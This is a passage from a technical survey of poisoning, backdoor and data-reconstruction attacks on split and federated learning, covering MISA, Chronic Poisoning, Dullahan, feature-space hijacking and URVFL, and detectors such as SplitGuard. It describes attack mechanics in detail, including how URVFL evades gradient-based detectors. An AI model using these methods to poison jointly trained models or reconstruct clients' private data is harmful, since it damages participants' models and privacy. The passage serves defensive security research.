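A server that checks coordinates one at a time would probably accept these values, since about 7% of a normal distribution lies at least 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. A check on the whole vector should detect them more reliably. If an embedding has 64 independent coordinates, each measured in standard deviations, the squared distance of an honest client's embedding from the class mean averages 64 and rarely exceeds 100. For MISA's embeddings it would always be about 144. They would also be unusually close together, because $\lambda = 0.05$ shrinks the differences between them to a twentieth. If the coordinates were correlated,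 the embeddings' distance from the mean would stand out less, but they would still be unusually close together.

Negative numbers may be an even simpler giveaway. Many networks end a layer with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If the bottom model ends with one, an honest client never sends a negative number, but subtracting $1.5\,\delta$ can produce many. The attacker would have to clip these to zero.

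For the bottom model, Wan and colleagues use an existing formulation called Min-Sum. The malicious client sends the average of the honest bottom models plus a perturbation, $w_m = \bar{w} + \gamma p$, where $p$ is a direction and $\gamma$ a magnitude. It makes the perturbation as large as possible under the constraint

$$\sum_i \|w_m - w_i\|^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \|w_i - w_j\|^2,$$

where the sums run over the honest clients. The left side is the malicious model's total squared distance from the honest models. The right side is the same quantity for the most isolated honest client. In other words, the false model must not look like more of an outlier than some honest client does.

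The constraint has a simpler form. The total squared distance from any point to $n$ models equals $n$ times its squared distance from their average, plus a constant. If the average weights all clients equally, the constant cancels and leaves

$$\gamma \|p\| \le \max_i \|w_i - \bar{w}\|.$$

The attacker's model can therefore be as far from the average as the furthest honest client's. For example, if three honest clients have single-parameter models with values 0, 1 and 5, their average is 2 and the furthest is 3 away, so the attacker can send −1. This value is outside the honest range, but its total squared distance to the honest models (1 + 4 + 36 = 41) is the same as that of the honest client at 5.

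This also explains why the attack works better when clients' data differ. Different data produce different honest models, and a wider spread gives the attacker more room. Wan and colleagues found that the damage shrank as clients' class mixes became more alike, though MISA still lowered accuracy by about 20 points when the mixes were nearly identical. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* concludes the opposite, that attacks are stronger on evenly distributed data. However, it compared CIFAR-10 with FEMNIST, using different models for the two datasets and a gentler attack on FEMNIST, where a first attempt had pushed accuracy below 10%.

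### Choosing a direction by trial

The constraint limits how far the false model can move but not which way. Earlier attacks fixed the direction in advance. Wan and colleagues argue that the best one depends on the dataset, the number of attackers and the aggregation rule, and they let the attacker find it during training from three candidates:

- the reverse of the average honest update, scaled to length one;
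- the negative of each parameter's standard deviation across clients;
- the negative of the sign of each parameter in the average update.

They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. They use Thompson sampling, where the attacker keeps a probability distribution for how well each direction works. Each round, the attacker draws a random number from each distribution, uses the direction with the highest number, and updates that direction's distribution with the result. This usually selects a direction that has worked well, but one with few trials is still sometimes chosen because its distribution is wide.

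The reward is how far the global model's direction turns, measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). A malicious client can compute something like this because the fed server sends it the new average every round. This feedback gives it an advantage over VILLAIN's attacker, who never receives any part of the jointly trained model.

The attacker sets $\gamma$ by finding a rough value with a binary search, then refining it in small steps. An older method searched only between 0.5 and 1.5 times its starting guess, so it could miss the best value if the guess was poor. With equal weights and a known direction, the simplified constraint gives the largest permitted $\gamma$ directly, so the search seems to be a convenience more than a source of the attack's strength.

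Wan and colleagues describe their assumptions as minimal because the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule. But the Min-Sum formula takes the honest clients' bottom models as input, and in split federated learning those go only to the fed server. The malicious clients could train honestly on their own data and use those models as stand-ins. The paper doesn't specify whether the experiments used stand-ins or the real models, and the attack would be harder to carry out in practice if it needs the real ones.

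### What MISA cost, and why the halves stop fitting

All of MISA's results are on CIFAR-10. The default setting has 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a network of five convolutional layers split at the third. Wan and colleagues also varied the malicious share from 5% to 25% and the split point from the first to the fourth convolutional layer. Every attack they tested did more damage with a deeper split. Besides the trimmed mean and the median, the tests include Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. The table gives the accuracy lost in the default setting, in percentage points. The "tailored attack" comes from *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*. It targets only the bottom model and assumes the attacker knows the aggregation rule.

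| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Embeddings only | Bottom model only | Both (MISA) | Tailored attack | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 52.13% | 5.90 | 4.82 | 15.19 | 42.13 | 6.87 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.78% | 4.57 | 29.96 | 32.97 | 27.77 | 7.06 |
| Median | 72.79% | 5.56 | 22.66 | 37.86 | 30.78 | 7.03 |

Altering embeddings alone caused losses of only 4.57 to 5.90 points, less than flipping labels did under every rule. The large losses came from false bottom models, either alone or combined with altered embeddings.

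MISA combines the attacks and does more damage than the separate attacks added together. Under the median, the separate attacks lowered accuracy by a total of 28.22 points, while MISA lowered it by 37.86. Under Krum, the figures were 10.72 and 15.19. Wan and colleagues attribute the excess to misalignment, meaning that the bottom model produces a different kind of embedding from the kind the top model has learned to process.

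This could happen, for example, in a toy network where the bottom model multiplies its input by $b$, the top model multiplies the result by $t$, and the correct answer is twice the input. Training might settle on $b = 1$ and $t = 2$. If an attacker pushes $t$ down to 1.6, the honest clients' gradients will raise $b$ to 1.25, which removes the error. If the attacker pushes $b$ down to 0.8 instead, the main server will raise $t$ to 2.5. But if the attacker holds both at these lower values, the network multiplies its input by 1.28, and neither model can compensate for the other.

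The trimmed-mean results don't fit this explanation. The drops from the separate attacks add up to 34.53 points, more than the 32.97-point drop from MISA. Adding the embedding attack to the bottom-model attack increased the drop by only 3 points, compared with 15 under the median. The table doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, so some of these differences could be noise. Misalignment is a plausible mechanism, supported by the results for two of the three rules on one dataset.

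Krum is also the only rule under which the tailored attack outperformed MISA, and it did so by a wide margin, reducing accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. Wan and colleagues reasonably object that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the server's rule, but an attacker would know it if the operator published it.

MISA is stealthy only in that the attacking clients may be hard for the server to identify. An operator with any test data would notice accuracy falling from 73% to 35%.

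Wan and colleagues present MISA as a challenge to the belief that split federated learning resists poisoning, and a loss of 38 points is hard to reconcile with that belief. But they didn't run the same attack on ordinary federated learning with the same network, so their results can't replace the claim of fivefold robustness with a new ratio. Their table also shows that the older attack already caused losses of about 28 to 42 points without touching an embedding. The 2022 results for deeper splits had already provided most of the evidence against the fivefold claim. MISA adds that a second channel can increase the damage and that the attacker needn't know the aggregation rule.

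### Smash Poisoning

Liu and colleagues attribute another embedding attack, Smash Poisoning (named after "smashed data"), to *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). MISA shifts embeddings using statistics of each class, whereas Smash Poisoning uses gradients the server returned in earlier rounds.

An honest client treats the gradient $g = \partial L / \partial e$ as a guide to lowering the loss. The attacker follows it uphill, a procedure called gradient ascent. In its simplest form, the client sends

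$$\hat{e} = e + \alpha\, g_{\text{past}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the gradient were current, a small step would raise the loss by about $\alpha \|g\|^2$. With $g = [0.3, -0.4]$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rise would be about 0.025. The attacker has to use a past gradient because the server computes the current one only after it has received the embedding. The old gradient will still point roughly uphill if the model has changed little since.

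Smash Poisoning takes little compute, since the client already has the gradients and needs no copy of the top model. It is less clear how much damage it does alone. In adversarial training, model builders do something similar to make a model more robust. They perturb samples to raise the loss, keep the true labels and train on the result. Small perturbations from Smash Poisoning might therefore do little harm, while large ones would make the embeddings conspicuous.

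Wu and colleagues tested the embedding attack on four datasets, alone and in three combinations. DatasetSmash also alters the training data, LabelSmash the labels, and WeightSmash the client's model parameters. Only the embedding attack alone and WeightSmash leave both the inputs and the labels unchanged.

In their summary of the results, Wu and colleagues list weight poisoning, WeightSmash and LabelSmash among the attacks that disrupt a trained model or leave damage that lasts after the attack stops, but they don't list Smash Poisoning alone or DatasetSmash. They introduce the list with "including", so the omission doesn't prove that either attack failed, but every attack they name changes parameters or labels. Liu and colleagues also report that adding label poisoning made Smash Poisoning significantly stronger, so the strength of the combined attack doesn't show what altered embeddings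 do by themselves.

This agrees with MISA's 5 or 6 points for embeddings alone. *HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025), a later paper on defences, defines separate attacks on embeddings, labels, raw data and model parameters, plus mixtures of them.

Wu and colleagues also found that an operator can improve robustness by adjusting the number of clients, the size of the embedding or the type of split. They designed a filter for malicious embeddings, but concluded that it is still difficult to remove the effects of poisoning entirely.

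### Shaping representations when no embedding is sent

In horizontal federated learning, clients send only model updates, so there is no embedding to alter in transit. A malicious client can still train its copy of the model to form embeddings in a particular way and hope that the change survives averaging.

In a conventional backdoor attack, the client adds a trigger to pictures of dogs, labels them "cat" and trains as usual. The model often learns to classify the triggered dogs as cats but represent them in a separate cluster, which a defender might find by examining the model's internal outputs.

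SPA, an attack from 2025, works through feature-space alignment instead. The client trains the model so that the embeddings of triggered images move towards those of real images from the target class. A general form of such a training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, \|f(x + \tau) - c\|^2,$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean data, $\tau$ is the trigger, $c$ is a typical embedding of the target class and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. A triggered dog then lands among the cats, and the last layers call it a cat without needing a special rule. BadVFL's attacker also brings two groups of embeddings together, but does it by editing images, while here the model itself changes.

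IPBA, also from 2025, attacks federated self-supervised learning, which trains a model without labels. A common method is to make two altered versions of one picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and to train the model to give both the same embedding. Someone else later trains a small classifier on these embeddings, with their own labels. The attacker has no labels to falsify, so it has to manipulate the representation instead. If triggered pictures get embeddings like those of the target class, the later classifier will inherit the backdoor. IPBA produces such embeddings with a trigger meant to be imperceptible to people.

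Neither attack is a representation-level attack in the strict sense. Both change how a model forms embeddings, but the trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to raw images during training and again at prediction time. An auditor with access to the malicious client's training images could in principle find this pattern. As with other input triggers, the attacker doesn't have to take part in the prediction.

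### Attacks on shared class prototypes

One family of horizontal methods, federated prototype learning, does send representations. Each client averages the embeddings of its samples in each class and sends these averages, called prototypes, to a server, so it sends one vector per class instead of one per sample. The server averages the prototypes across clients to get global prototypes, and each client then trains its model to keep its own embeddings close to them.

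A false prototype therefore affects honest clients directly. If the global prototype for "dog" moves, every honest client will train its model to move its representations of dogs with it. A malicious client in split federated learning can only influence honest clients' representations indirectly, through the top model's gradients or the average of the bottom models.

*BAPFL* (2025) presents a backdoor attack of this kind. The malicious client adds a trigger to images and measures the distance between each image's embedding and the global prototype of its true class. It trains its local model on the images with the largest distances and averages their embeddings within each class to get a "trigger prototype". It then uploads a poisoned prototype that points in the opposite direction to the trigger prototype, which moves the global prototype away from the triggered images. Honest clients pull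 the embeddings of their clean images towards the new global prototype, leaving triggered images further from their true class.

Suppose the global prototype for "dog" is $[4, 2]$ and the trigger prototype is $[5, 4]$, a distance of 2.24. One way to flip the trigger prototype is to reflect it through the global one, which gives $[3, 0]$. If two of ten clients send this and the other eight send $[4, 2]$, the new average is $[3.8, 1.6]$, and its distance to the trigger prototype grows to 2.68. Reflecting through the origin would instead give $[-5, -4]$, which has the same length as the trigger prototype but lies far from any honest dog prototype, so the server could easily reject it. *BAPFL* compares its own flipping method with both reflections and reports finer control over the direction and length of the result.

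This is closer to the strict definition than SPA or IPBA, because the client uploads a vector that isn't the average embedding of its data. It doesn't fully meet the definition, since the attacker still uses an input trigger to build the false prototype and set off the backdoor.

*PPFPL* (2025), a defence for federated prototype learning, considers a different attacker. Its malicious clients alter the features or labels of their training data and upload the prototypes computed from that data, without changing the prototypes directly. In a purely representation-level attack, the client would leave its data unchanged, compute the correct prototype and upload a different vector instead.

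When clients send prototypes, the server has only a few vectors per client to inspect, but it can't see the spread of the individual embeddings. Averaging would hide the tight cluster that MISA's altered embeddings form. A false prototype is also averaged with those of other clients, which dilutes its effect. Among 100 clients with equal weight, one attacker moves the global prototype by a hundredth of the distance between its vector and the honest average, whereas the insurer in two-party vertical split learning supplies half of every joined embedding.

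## Attacks by the server

Unlike a malicious client, a malicious server never sees raw inputs and can't run a client's bottom model, but it computes the gradients from which every client learns to form embeddings. Attempts to plant a backdoor from the server have given conflicting results.

### A first attempt that mostly failed

In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) gave the attacking server generous conditions. The clients are honest, send their labels to the server and take turns training one shared bottom model. The server knows that model's architecture and has as much data as each client, from the same distribution. The trigger is an 8×8 square of random pixels, which is large for images of 28×28 or 32×32 pixels.

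In their first method, the server secretly runs a client of its own, the surrogate client, and puts the trigger and the target label on half of its images. At each step the server combines two losses,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{surrogate}},$$

and returns gradients to both clients. Tajalli and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.5 to as little as 0.04 to give the triggered images more weight.

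This might not work, because the surrogate's loss in the formula doesn't depend on the honest client's embedding $e$, so its derivative with respect to $e$ is zero. If the server computes gradients in the ordinary way, the honest client receives $\alpha\, \partial L_{\text{honest}}/\partial e$, a scaled-down version of its usual gradient. The trigger can influence the client only indirectly, through a top model that has learned from the surrogate's images.

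The second method uses an autoencoder, here a network that converts clean embeddings into triggered ones. The server trains two copies of the whole model on its own data, one clean and one backdoored. It feeds the clean copy an ordinary image and the backdoored copy the same image with the trigger. It then trains the autoencoder on the resulting pairs of embeddings. During real training, the server passes half of the clients' embeddings through the autoencoder before they reach the top model.

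Tajalli and colleagues tested three networks with up to seven clients. The surrogate client reached an ASR of 100% on MNIST, though one of the networks, a ResNet, resisted it in nearly every setting. The best results on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 were 78.6% and 78.7%, both with the shallowest split. Most other settings did far worse. The autoencoder's ASR was close to zero almost everywhere.

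Even the success on MNIST may have little to do with changes in the client. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that a few simple layers pass a large square through to the embedding without being trained on it, and the poisoned top model then recognises it. A 4×4 square reached at most 30%, which fits this explanation. The backdoor was also fragile, since retraining just the last layer on clean MNIST images cut ASR from 100% to 57.41%.

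They also give a theoretical reason for the failures. The update to a weight in the bottom model is the product of an error signal, which the server controls, and the value arriving from the layer below, which comes from the client's clean data. To reproduce the update that a triggered image would cause, the server would have to correct for values it can't see. This is a good argument that the server can't copy a poisoned client's updates exactly, but it doesn't rule out that some other series of gradients could make the bottom model sensitive to the trigger.

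### Chronic Poisoning

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, found such a series. Their server builds its own bottom model that encodes the trigger well, then trains the clients' model to produce the same kind of embeddings. The attack has three stages:

1. **Steal.** Clients train normally. Between their turns, the server freezes the top model and uses it to train a shadow model, its own version of the bottom model, on a small dataset that includes triggered images. An auxiliary classifier learns to tell triggered embeddings from clean ones, and this pushes the shadow model to keep them distinct.
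2. **Fine-tune.** The server trains the shadow model, top model and auxiliary classifier together, without the clients, until the combination handles both clean and triggered images well.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes the shadow and top models and trains a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the shadow model's embeddings from the clients'. It sends the clients gradients that make their embeddings harder to tell apart from the shadow model's, as well as ordinary gradients for the main task.

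The attack changes how the bottom model represents clean images and relies on this change carrying over to triggered images. The clients' images and labels stay the same, and no client processes a triggered image during training.

This server knows less than Tajalli and colleagues' attacker. It doesn't know the bottom model's architecture, and it has only 500 images for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10, about 1% and 5% of what the clients hold. But the attack takes a lot of the clients' time. On MNIST, there were 10 epochs of normal training and then 40 of implanting.

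The experiments used ten clients, a ResNet18 network and a white square as the trigger. The table gives results for a split after the network's first residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around them).

| Dataset | Main accuracy without attack | Main accuracy with attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6% | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
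| CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 51.4% | 91.2% |

On MNIST, the attack raised the main task's error rate from 0.9% to 5.7%. Yu and colleagues call this effect limited, but anyone familiar with typical MNIST results would notice it. A client would find it harder to notice on an unfamiliar task, particularly if the server also reports the accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the ASR also varied around its average, from 52% to 99%, depending on the image's true class and the attacker's target.

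When the split came before the first residual block, ASR was lower on all four datasets (88.5% on MNIST, for example). Tajalli and colleagues had found instead that deeper splits defeated the attack. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra block gives the client's part more room to encode the trigger. That may be right, but their two splits differ by only one block and both leave most of the network on the server, so the results are weak evidence about a client that holds half the layers.

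### Dullahan's changes after training

Chronic Poisoning needs the clients' labels, and it alters gradients that a client might inspect. *Dullahan* attacks U-shaped split learning, so it has to work without labels. The server also waits until training is over before tampering with anything.

During the last epoch, the server only records the embeddings it receives. It then trains a surrogate for the bottom model, again with a discriminator. This time the training moves the surrogate's embeddings towards the clients' and leaves the clients' model unchanged. The server needs its own images of the same kind, about a tenth as many as the clients have. The surrogate is only a rough copy. A ResNet50 classified 55.48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with the surrogate as its bottom model, compared with 81.30% with the original.

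The server next runs its images through the surrogate $f'$ with and without a 4×4 white square. For each coordinate $j$ of the embedding, it computes the average change

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f'(x_i)_j - f'(x_i^*)_j \right|,$$

where $x_i^*$ is image $x_i$ with the square added. It keeps the coordinates with the largest changes, 50 by default. Their average values on triggered images form the trigger embedding.

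The server also needs a substitute for the target label. It sorts the outputs of its own layers into as many clusters as there are classes, and uses its images of the target class to find the closest cluster. The centre of that cluster is the target $t_e$. Finally, it fine-tunes its layers $f_s$ to reduce two errors at once:

$$\|f_s(t_l) - t_e\|_2 \quad \text{and} \quad \|f_s(e_i) - o_i\|_2.$$

The first error trains the layers to map the trigger embedding $t_l$ to the target. The second preserves normal behaviour by keeping the output for each recorded embedding $e_i$ close to $o_i$, its output before the tampering.

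Across three networks and three datasets, ASR ranged from 75.4% to 100%, and main accuracy never fell by more than 1.18 points. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results alongside those of the two earlier attacks, but it isn't a ranking because the networks differ.

| Attack | Who has the labels | Server's own data | When the server tampers | ASR | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client (Tajalli and colleagues) | Clients and server | As much as each client | Throughout training | 78.7% at best, mostly much lower | About 60% with the LeNet network, near its normal level |
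| Chronic Poisoning (Yu and colleagues) | Clients and server | About 5% of the clients' total | After normal training, through gradients | 91.8% | Down from 93.9% to 88.2% |
| *Dullahan* | Clients only | About a tenth of the clients' total | After all training, in its own layers | 75.4% to 81.4% | Down by 1.05 to 1.18 points |

The attack also worked when the server didn't know the bottom model's architecture. In this setting on CIFAR-10, ASR was around 70% for ResNet50, and main accuracy fell by up to 3.3 points across the three networks.

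ASR was less predictable on some combinations of network and dataset. With ResNext50 on MNIST, ASR varied between 60.5% and 99.7% as the number of trigger coordinates changed. An attacker would struggle to choose the best number because it can't test the backdoor on the real bottom model.

While the server still runs the middle layers, it can return an output typical of any class at any time without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful if the server hands its layers over to someone else, or if it is meant to let outsiders set off the trigger with a white square. In the second case, the relevant measure is the ASR on images that carry the square, but the paper's definition of ASR leaves it unclear whether the tests used such images or inserted the trigger values directly into embeddings.

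*Dullahan* tests only one defence, adding Gaussian noise to the clients' training data. At the higher noise level, ResNet50's main accuracy without any attack dropped from 81.30% to 74.30%, while the attack's success rate rose from 75.4% to 83.3%. Noise on the inputs is a weak defence against a backdoor in the server's layers. Inspecting gradients would not help either, because the server does not tamper with the gradients it sends to clients. The paper concludes that clients need to examine the server's network after training, which would require the server to give them access to it.

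### Steering embeddings into a space the server can invert

The discriminator in these backdoor attacks comes from feature-space hijacking, a privacy attack that Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) introduced in *Unleashing the Tiger*. In this attack, the server reconstructs the clients' private data instead of poisoning a prediction. As in Chronic Poisoning, the inputs and labels stay fixed while false gradients change the representation.

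The server abandons the task it agreed to train. It needs a public dataset of the same kind as the clients' (faces, if they have faces), but no labels, and it doesn't have to know the bottom model's architecture. On the public data it trains an encoder $\tilde{f}$, which turns images into embeddings, and a decoder that turns those embeddings back into images. It also trains a discriminator $D$ to output a high probability for the encoder's embeddings and a low one for the client's. The client's gradients come from the loss

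$$L_f = \log\bigl(1 - D(f(x))\bigr).$$

If the discriminator gives a client's embedding a probability of 0.1, the loss is $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.30$. The client's software lowers the loss as it would in honest training, which moves the client's embeddings into the region occupied by the encoder's embeddings. Once the two regions overlap, the server can run the client's embeddings through its decoder and get approximate copies of the private images.

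MNIST digits were recognisable within about 1,000 training iterations, and photographs of faces took about 3,000. Giving the client more layers mainly slowed the attack and hardly affected the final quality of the reconstructions. The attack also recovered digits that Pasquini and colleagues had removed from the public dataset, with a slightly larger error for most of them. When they replaced the decoder with a classifier, the server could infer the gender of the person in a photograph more than 90% of the time.

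In one proposed defence, the client adds a penalty to its own loss for embeddings that depend too closely on the raw input. Pasquini and colleagues overcame it by multiplying the server's loss by 25. Although the client chooses the penalty's weight, the server can outweigh it by scaling up the gradients it sends back.

They also doubted that clients could detect the attack, because a client doesn't have the full network and so can't check whether it is learning the right task. If the client asks for evidence, the server can train an honest model on the side and show that model's results.

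### What a client can test in its gradients

*SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) detects a hijacking server by using the fact that the loss $L_f$ contains no label. In honest training, changing an image's label changes the gradient the server returns, whereas a hijacking server would return the same gradient whatever the label.

They first ruled out a simpler check, in which the client trains a small classifier on its own embeddings and becomes suspicious if the classifier performs badly. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 28.26% accuracy after honest training and 28.88% when the server had trained on random labels. This check was unlikely to work because embeddings that let a server rebuild an image must also contain enough information to classify it.

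With SplitGuard, the client occasionally sends a fake batch, in which it has randomised the labels. It discards the resulting update so that the model doesn't learn from it, but keeps the gradients, $F$, for comparison with the regular ones, $R$. It also divides the regular gradients at random into two groups, $R_1$ and $R_2$, to see how much they differ among themselves. The comparison uses the angle $a$ between the summed gradients of two sets and the difference $d$ between their average lengths:

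$$S = \frac{a(F,R)\,d(F,R) - a(R_1,R_2)\,d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2)}.$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The client then converts $S$ into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, which is $1/(1+e^{-7S})$ in the default setting.

Suppose the fake gradients differ from the regular ones by 1.5 radians in angle and 0.8 in length, while the two regular groups differ by 0.5 radians and 0.1. Then $S = (1.2 - 0.05)/0.9 \approx 1.28$, and the score is above 0.999. Under hijacking, fake and regular gradients differ no more than two regular groups do, so the numerator is close to zero and the score is close to 0.5. Erdoğan and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.9.

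They ran 100 honest and 100 hijacked training runs on each dataset, all limited to the first epoch. Every decision rule they tried detected every hijacked run. The rules differed in how often they raised a false alarm in honest training:

| Rule for raising the alarm | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score below 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
| Average of last 10 below 0.9 | 0% | 3% | 29% | 75% |
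| Average of last 20 below 0.9 | 0% | 1% | 21% | 45% |
| Most groups of five scores average below 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |

False alarms were more common on harder tasks. A model that has learned little doesn't react much to wrong labels, so honest training looks like hijacking at first. The extra angle between fake and regular gradients was about 60° on MNIST but only about 10° on the two CIFAR datasets.

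The most reliable rule is also the slowest. It decided 55% to 70% of the way through the first epoch, which gave the server time to improve its reconstructions. On the CIFAR datasets, the reconstructed images still lacked distinguishing features when the rule raised the alarm. MNIST images leaked sooner, but a client training on MNIST could use the fastest rule, which raised a false alarm in only 1% of honest runs and stopped the attack while the reconstructions were still little more than noise.

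SplitGuard had no consistent effect on main accuracy. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 24.16 seconds with it and 19.73 without, about 22% longer.

The server can try to evade detection by mixing the honest task into the attack. Erdoğan and colleagues tested a server that returned gradients from the average of the hijacking loss and the classification loss. The scores rose, but all the rules still detected every attack. Chronic Poisoning's implant stage also combines a classification loss with a discriminator's, so SplitGuard might detect it too. But Yu and colleagues didn't run a gradient check, and their implanting starts after the model has learned the main task. SplitGuard's first-epoch tests don't cover that stage.

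*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a second detector, Gradient Scrutinizer, which needs no fake batches. According to *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the client checks whether gradients are more similar for samples with the same label than for samples with different labels. In honest training, two images of a 3 should get more similar gradients than a 3 and an 8. A hijacking server's gradients need not show this difference. Shabbir and colleagues also list SplitOut, a later detector that uses outlier detection.

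### Putting the labels back into the attack

SplitGuard and Gradient Scrutinizer both test whether gradients depend on labels, as an honest server's gradients do. A dishonest server can also send gradients that depend on labels. URVFL, which Yao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, exploits this.

The attacker is the party that holds the labels in vertical split learning, and in this setup it also holds some of the features. Before training starts, it builds an encoder and decoder from an auxiliary dataset a tenth the size of the training set. This dataset must contain labels and all the features, including those that the other clients hold, so the attacker needs much more than in the 2020 attack, where unlabelled public images were enough.

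During training, URVFL replaces the top model with a discriminator that has two outputs per class. For handwritten digits there would be 20, such as "real 3" and "fake 3". The discriminator learns to put the encoder's embedding of a 3 under "real 3" and a client's under "fake 3". The client then receives the gradient that would move its embedding towards "real 3":

$$L_M = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(y^+, D(h)\bigr),$$

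where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $h$ is the client's embedding and $y^+$ is the "real" version of the sample's true label.

A 3 and an 8 now get different gradients, and a wrong label produces a different gradient from the right one, as in honest training. Every term in URVFL's loss depends on the labels, whereas the mixed loss that SplitGuard detected adds an honest term to a hijacking term that still ignores them. Yao and colleagues tried the mixed loss with two older attacks on MNIST, and SplitGuard detected both.

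In their tests, an alarm stops the client from updating its bottom model, so a detected attack produces worse reconstructions. On Credit, a dataset of financial records, the mean squared error of feature-space hijacking rose from 0.50 to 0.79 when clients used SplitGuard. URVFL's error was 0.42 with or without the detector. The alarm rule compared the average of the last ten scores with a threshold of 0.9. The same rule raised false alarms in 29% of Erdoğan and colleagues' honest CIFAR-10 runs, so a lenient threshold doesn't explain why URVFL evaded detection.

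Gradient Scrutinizer was a less effective detector even before it was tested against URVFL. Yao and colleagues found that its scores fluctuated enough to cause frequent misjudgments, so they averaged the scores and set the threshold at 0.8. They couldn't get it to work on Credit at all. On RT_IOT2022, a network traffic dataset, URVFL had an error of 1.38 regardless of the detector, compared with 1.58 for feature-space hijacking with no detector.

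An attack can evade a detector and still recover little useful data. Yao and colleagues standardised the features in both datasets to a variance of 1, so always guessing the average value would give an error of about 1. Compared with that baseline, URVFL recovered a good deal of information from Credit, but its reconstructions of the network traffic were probably poor, even though they were better than those of most competing attacks.

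The tests also gave the clients access to the labels, which they wouldn't normally have in vertical split learning because the server holds them. SplitGuard requires a client to randomise labels, and Gradient Scrutinizer requires it to know which samples share one. An ordinary client couldn't run either check unless it first obtained the labels some other way, so a server could often use the cruder 2020 attack without facing either check.

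## Why general-purpose defences miss altered embeddings

Defences against poisoned training data existed long before VILLAIN, but researchers built most of them for models trained in one place or for horizontal federated learning. A server in vertical split learning can try them on the embeddings it receives or on its top model. Bai and colleagues tested several against VILLAIN, their own attack, in 2023, and Dou and colleagues tested an overlapping set in 2026. Some weakened VILLAIN's backdoor, but none removed it from a model that still worked well.

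### A toy embedding and its trigger

A toy example shows how little evidence a defence may have. Suppose the insurer's embedding has 64 coordinates, which vary across customers as independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The insurer adds 0.4 to 16 coordinates and subtracts 0.4 from another 16. The embedding size and the shift follow VILLAIN's default settings, and the total of 32 altered coordinates matches one of the trigger sizes that Bai and colleagues tried.

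The trigger's length is $0.4\sqrt{32} \approx 2.26$. Two honest embeddings are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 64} \approx 11.3$ apart, because the difference in each of their 64 coordinates has variance 2. The trigger therefore moves a customer's embedding by only a fifth of the typical distance between two random customers' embeddings.

A common score for a detection test is the AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random poisoned embedding above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The simplest test ranks embeddings by length. The squared length of a clean embedding averages 64, with a standard deviation of 11.3. The trigger raises the average by only $32 \times 0.4^2 = 5.12$, so the AUROC is about 0.62.

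A server that knew the trigger could detect altered embeddings much better. It could add the 16 coordinates where the trigger has a plus sign, subtract the 16 where it has a minus sign, and divide by $\sqrt{32}$. For clean embeddings this score has a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises it by the full 2.26. The AUROC is then $\Phi(2.26/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.95$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

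The server's operator doesn't know the pattern, but the top model can learn a similar weighted sum in training, so even such a small trigger works as a backdoor.

Joining the embeddings makes the length test even weaker. If three honest clients also send 64 coordinates each, the squared length of the joined vector has a standard deviation of 22.6. The trigger still adds only 5.12, so the AUROC drops to about 0.56.

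### Comparing clients with different features

Many defences in horizontal federated learning compare clients with each other. This makes sense there because a given parameter has the same role in every client's copy of the model. If nine clients report about 0.3 for a parameter and the tenth reports 5, the tenth client's value is suspicious.

In vertical split learning, the third number in the bank's embedding might reflect account balances and the third number in the insurer's might reflect past claims, so a difference between them isn't suspicious. The order of the coordinates is also arbitrary. If the insurer had put its coordinates in a different order before training began, the top model could have learned just as well, but a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison with the bank's embedding would have given a different result.

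Bai and colleagues conclude that a server can't find a malicious participant by using outlier detection across participants. They suggest comparing each participant's embeddings with its own past ones instead, since an attacker may not poison every epoch. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu and colleagues add that clients may use different bottom-model architectures, and that malicious clients may collude to look alike. With only two participants, there is no majority to compare against.

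A server can still learn which combinations of embeddings normally occur together, as *VFLIP* (2024) does for vertical federated learning. Comparing clients is also more reasonable for the bottom models in split federated learning, where all clients have the same features. However, MISA did heavy damage there even with Krum, the trimmed mean or the median as the defence.

### Comparing customers

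Dou and colleagues adapted three of these methods to compare samples instead of clients. In the bank example, each sample would be one customer's joined embedding. They also tested added noise and two kinds of pruning.

The attacker, one of four clients, poisoned 1% of all training embeddings, starting at round 80 of 120. Each cell in the table gives VILLAIN's attack success rate, then main accuracy.

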